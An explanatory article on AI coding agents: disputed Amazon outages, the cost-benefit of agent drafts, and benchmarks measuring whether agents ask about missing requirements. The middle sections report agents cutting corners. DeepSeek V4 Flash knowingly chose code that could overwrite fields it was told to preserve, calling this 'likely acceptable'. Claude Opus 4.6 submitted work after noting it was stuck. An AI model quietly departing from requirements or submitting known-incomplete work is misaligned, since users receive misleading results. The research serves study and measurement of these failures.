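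The question about incidents covers any incident linked to an AI tool, however small the link. The published figures also don't show how many of the same firms had incidents before they adopted AI. Among large companies with complicated software, most could well have had them.

Records of automatic checks are better evidence than opinions, even when the records come from a vendor. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million sets of checks by CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software. Overall activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of its software fell by 7%. The share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. These figures are consistent with teams producing more code than they can get working, but they don't show which failed builds contained model-written code.

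### The outages at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. One lasted about six hours and left shoppers unable to check out or see prices. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and said that for some new uses of AI, "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

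Amazon disputed that AI-written code had caused the outages. It said that none of the incidents involved such code and only one involved AI tools (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the cause was unrelated to AI, and blamed its systems for letting an engineering team's mistake have such a broad effect.

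These two statements are compatible only if the agent's advice doesn't count as a cause. Amazon could reasonably say that the engineer should have checked the advice and that a safeguard should have limited the damage. But without the advice, the engineer might not have made the change. An experienced colleague might have known the page was out of date.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a new approval rule, but Amazon denied introducing one. Roytburg cites internal documents, reported by CNBC, in which a senior manager announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

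A similar dispute arose in February. GeekWire reports that Amazon's cloud division rejected a Financial Times report that the company's coding tools had caused at least two outages there. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* says Amazon admitted one limited interruption and attributed it to access controls that a user had misconfigured.

Outsiders can't settle these disputes. Amazon has said it has no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but it has not released data that others could analyse, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Even with a full account of every outage, calculating a failure rate for AI-assisted changes would require knowing how many caused no trouble. A comparison would require the same figures for changes people made without AI.

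### Why heavy use and frequent defects are compatible

Anthropic, which builds Claude, stated in a securities filing that the model wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported in October 2026. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review this work instead of writing each line themselves. The figure doesn't measure how many drafts engineers rejected or how often they had to repair the code later.

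Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public repository for its agent Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. These data also exclude work the project did not accept.

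A company can benefit from a model whose drafts are often bad. Suppose a change takes an engineer four hours by hand. With an agent, the engineer spends 15 minutes writing the request and 30 minutes reviewing the draft, and 40% of drafts need another 1.5 hours of repairs. The average is 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.35 hours, about a third of the time by hand. The engineer would gladly keep using the agent, even if they complained about its mistakes every day.

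The same agent slows the engineer down on changes that take only one hour by hand. If the engineer discards the bad drafts and writes those changes by hand, the average is 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.15 hours, which is 15% longer than working without the agent. Engineers who know a project very well are more likely to be in this position, because they can make many changes quickly themselves.

More output can also bring more incidents, even if each change is only slightly riskier. In 400 hours, the engineer could make 100 changes by hand, at four hours each, or about 296 with the agent. If 2% of the handmade changes and 3% of the agent's changes contain a fault that gets past review, the agent's changes introduce about nine faults and the handmade ones two, a more than fourfold difference.

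Whether the company still gains depends on what those faults cost. One payment function that reports success without charging anyone matters more than nine misplaced buttons, because the shop gives away goods. Counting only the hours saved, as this example does, leaves out that loss.

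## What happens when the request leaves requirements out?

The engineer in that example spends 15 minutes writing each request, which is rarely enough time to state everything the finished change must do. A request that leaves out such requirements is underspecified. The users whom Tufano and colleagues interviewed blamed some of their problems on their own prompts. Researchers test how many failures a fuller request would prevent by giving the same model the same task with and without the missing requirements.

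### How a model fills a gap

The request "Add an export button to this page" doesn't specify the file format, the period to cover, whether to include cancelled orders, how to sort the rows, or which currency to use for foreign sales. The code has to handle each of these somehow, and if the project's files don't indicate how, the model will probably write whatever most programs do.

For a single decision this often works. Suppose that the commonest choice suits 70% of clients, that the request leaves five such decisions open, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that all five guesses are right is

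0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

If the model has a 70% chance of getting each of the five decisions right, and the decisions are independent, it delivers what the client wanted about 17% of the time. On average it gets 3.5 of the five right, and the button may look finished until someone opens the file. Real preferences are often linked, which makes the model more likely to get all five right. If they were perfectly linked, the figure would be 70%.

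Writing better code does not raise the 17%. An experienced programmer given just the same sentence would do better only by asking about the missing requirements or by guessing them more accurately, for instance from knowing what accounts departments usually want.

Some questions help much more than others. Suppose the usual choice suits 95% of clients on each of four decisions but only 30% on a fifth. A model that guesses all five gets them all right 24% of the time. Asking about the fifth decision raises this to 81%.

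### One hundred freelance jobs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much agents gain by asking for clarification. On Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, they found 122 jobs with at least $4,000 in total payments, eight milestones and 20 messages, and kept 100 that could run on a local computer and be checked by tests. They used GPT-6 Astra to list the requirements that mattered for delivery, based on each client's first request and later conversation with the freelancer. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. The tasks had 512 requirements in total, with three to seven per task.

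The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder with some code and data. It can inspect the folder and ask any number of questions of a simulated client, a model that has the full requirements. Another model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and makes sure it answers only what the agent asked, so the agent can't get the whole specification by saying "tell me everything".

When the agent decides it has enough information, the conversation ends and it builds the software without further contact. It passes the task only if the software passes every test. In a separate copy of the conversation, the agent also answers a question about each requirement, for example which cancellations qualify for a refund. These answers determine its clarification score, and incomplete answers get half marks.

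| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Individual requirements met (%) | Clarification score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 85.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 82.4 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 82.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 77.8 | 73.2 |

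With only 100 tasks, small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's pass rate runs from 58% to 76%. The model met nearly nine in ten requirements but failed a third of the tasks, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. With five requirements per task, it would have passed only about 54% of tasks if its misses were independent, so they must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

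### Missing information and missing skill

Li and colleagues repeated the 100 tasks with two of the models under two other conditions. In one, the agent had no contact with the client. In the other, it received the complete requirements at the start, but not the tests.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
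| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Luna passed 6 of 100 tasks without contact, 49 when it could ask questions, and 75 with complete requirements, which left 25 that it failed even with all the information. It passed 26 fewer tasks by asking than with complete requirements (confidence interval 14 to 37) because it hadn't obtained some of the information or had misunderstood it. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5, 39 and 71 tasks, a shortfall of 32 from asking, and failed 29 even with complete requirements. These shortfalls are differences between totals, so they don't identify particular tasks, and some tasks may have passed with less information and failed with more.

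Missing information was by far the larger problem when the agent had no contact. Luna failed 94 tasks in that condition, and giving the same model complete requirements removed 69 of those failures. The first row of the table therefore understates how well Luna can program. Missing information doesn't explain every failure, though, because a quarter of the tasks still failed with complete requirements, as the last row shows.

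After Luna had asked its questions, 51 failures remained, and complete requirements would have removed about half of them. That half could count as missing information, because the model didn't have the requirements, or as missing skill, because the client would have supplied them. Excluding unusually short or long conversations, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on which of the nine models was used, when the agent ended the conversation. Once the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents' answers about it were wrong in only about 3% to 6% of cases and incomplete in another 2% to 15%. The main weakness therefore seems to be ending the conversation too early, which a client paying a freelancer to find out what the job involves would consider a lack of skill.

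An agent can also state a requirement correctly and still fail to meet it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that badly formed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its code first converted the data into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results instead of an error.

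In other cases, an agent considers a requirement and decides it doesn't have to meet it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a task in which code had to use new data to repair a record's failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash considered a design that did this, then chose one that could overwrite the correct fields. In its reasoning, it called the second design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

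Wang and Zhang reduced such failures by interrupting the agent before it wrote code. They asked it to advise the project's maintainers on where the task description might need to change, and to list each requirement it planned to handle differently. They then told it that the description would stay as it was and had it recheck those choices. On 113 long tasks, this raised Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%. The improvement disappeared when they dropped the advisory role and asked directly about departures from the requirements.

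### How far these figures reach

The prompt in SWE-Clar told agents to ask about unclear requirements, so the middle row of the comparison doesn't show what they would do without that instruction. The simulated client was also unusually helpful. Unlike real clients, who forget things and change their minds, it knew every requirement, always replied, and had its mistakes corrected before the agent saw them.

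The score without client contact may be too low. The tests depend on how the software starts and what its inputs and outputs look like, and the agent had to learn some of these details from the client. An agent that guessed them wrongly could fail even if its software was otherwise good. The gap between the scores with and without contact also depends on how much the researchers withheld, and an everyday request may leave out less.

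GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but it also helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions. This may have given it an advantage, because the tasks reflect its own interpretation of what the clients wanted. Luna simulated the client, checked the replies and graded the agents' answers, although only the tests determined whether a task passed. Several team members work for Upwork. The three-way comparison covers only two inexpensive models, so it doesn't show how many of Astra's 33 failures were due to missing information rather than missing skill.

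SWE-Clar has no human baseline. Freelancers did the original jobs, but they worked with the real clients, and nobody ran these tests on their software. The 67% therefore doesn't show whether Astra does better or worse than an experienced freelancer would under the same conditions.

### Do agents ask without being told to?

Older models hardly ever asked about missing requirements. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code samples. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full issue. Unless explicitly told to ask, they almost never did, even when very little of the issue remained. When the prompt required them to ask, all six models solved more of the shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text.

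Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether models could tell a complete issue from a shortened one. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none about 44% of the shortened issues and asked needless questions about 8% of the complete ones. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. Most models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any of the three prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 93% of the complete issues under the strongest prompt.

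Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, not all of them coding. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Agents asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of the underspecified runs in three of the scaffolds, and in 27% in the fourth. The table shows results for the complete version and the three versions with something missing.

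| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints, such as which data is off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so some tasks went unfinished because the agent sensibly stopped to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

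The last row resembles the export that includes customers' telephone numbers. The agent has everything it needs to finish, so nothing prompts it to stop, and the user receives a working file that breaks a rule. The zero is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers supplied tools that made the hidden rules easy to break. Unstated security requirements create a similar problem, since the feature works without them.

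Operations work, such as deleting old files or restarting servers, offers less chance to correct a wrong guess. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 such tasks. Some versions named the target exactly, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could fit several targets. Across five combinations of model and scaffold, the share of runs in which the agent asked for clarification ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. Among the runs in which an agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest.

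Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The scaffold mattered more. The same OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes asking easier. None of the models tested was among the strongest of 2026.

### Do they ask about the right things?

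An agent that is willing to ask must still notice what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps that an agent can resolve only by asking. For instance, one query must count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the agent isn't told how short a stop must be to count as quick. The agent can question a simulated human, which answers only questions about the gaps.

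These are the results for software engineering. A model solves a task if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
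| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The models did better on database queries, solving 5.3% to 39.3% of them when they had to ask for missing details. Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks depend more on general engineering practice, so models make guesses "drawn from common patterns" and don't notice that details are missing.

The benchmark's design causes part of the collapse. The researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it without answers, and an agent must fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 1.5% of the time. The number of gaps found is therefore a better measure of how well the models ask questions than the number of tasks solved.

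A model can notice a gap and still fail. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used much smaller problems. It made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming exercises, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents, prompted to ask for clarification, then questioned a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, averaging 1.5 turns for each one it recovered, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3%, averaging 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one question, got an answer and then asked another.

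The same researchers gave GPT-4o the exercises without letting it ask questions, and it solved 8.94% of the ambiguous versions, compared with 89.02% of the clarified ones. Vague terms such as "clean up" lowered the score most. A newer model would also have to guess what "clean up" means. The high recovery rates are probably due in large part to the exercises being short, because the missing condition is one of only a few things to ask about, while a whole repository has many more.

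Models can learn to ask better questions about missing requirements. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adding a reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions in software engineering, and training on software engineering improved its questions about database queries. This suggests that the usual rewards for finished work have left the skill undeveloped.

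### Why an agent shouldn't ask about everything

Missing information causes many failures, but agents shouldn't ask about every uncertainty, because questions take up the user's time and many have no useful answer.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions are worth asking. They made 700 underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified issues by hiding different kinds of information, and a mid-sized open model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Hiding error messages and similar details of the failure appeared to lower the success rate most, although there was too little data to rank the kinds of information reliably.

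The researchers then had models write questions about 500 underspecified issues and counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer. A user can respond to "Share the stack trace" (the list of calls that led to an error), but usually can't answer "What is the middleware execution order?" because the person reporting a fault rarely sees the software's internals. As models asked more questions, a smaller share of them were answerable and the success rate levelled off.

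On 250 of the issues, the team compared GPT-5 with a small model it had trained to ask relevant, answerable questions.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

The small model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. On one issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and the small model asked none. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions solved 24.4% of the tasks, hardly more than without asking any questions. The full issue is an imperfect guide to what users can answer, however, since a real user could often find out by running a command.

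Frequent questions can also make people careless about the important ones. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Someone who nearly always clicks "yes" may stop reading the requests.

The timing of questions matters too. In SWE-Clar, letting agents keep asking while they coded lowered Luna's pass rate from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused earlier assumptions with later answers. But an agent that asks before looking at anything misses most of the gaps. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Both results suggest that agents should read the files first, then ask their questions before writing code. Claude Sonnet 4 worked this way in Ambig-SWE and learned about as much from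 four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask can be put as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, C the cost of a wrong guess, a the probability that the user can answer, and q the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

a × (1 − p) × C > q

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the user's time and the user can answer it 80% of the time. If the agent is 70% sure of the file format and a wrong choice would take two hours to fix, asking saves an average of 0.8 × 0.3 × 120, or about 29 minutes of rework, so the agent should ask. If it is 90% sure how to sort the rows and a mistake would take five minutes to fix, asking saves less than half a minute of rework on average, so the agent should pick an order and mention it in the pull request description.

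Asking can be worthwhile even when the agent's guess is probably right, if a mistake would do serious damage. If the agent is 98% sure that the export may include every column, but a leak of personal details would create 200 hours of work for the company, asking saves more than three hours on average. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested failed to take this into account, acting about as often when a mistake could do serious damage as when it could not.

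In this calculation, p is the hardest part to estimate. An agent that has never read about the earlier leak has little reason to doubt that the staff want every column, and may set p so close to 1 that asking seems unnecessary. It can estimate C more easily, because the column is named "telephone" and the file will leave the system. Those two facts are reason enough to ask whether the file should include the phone numbers, and anyone who was at the lunch could answer in one word.
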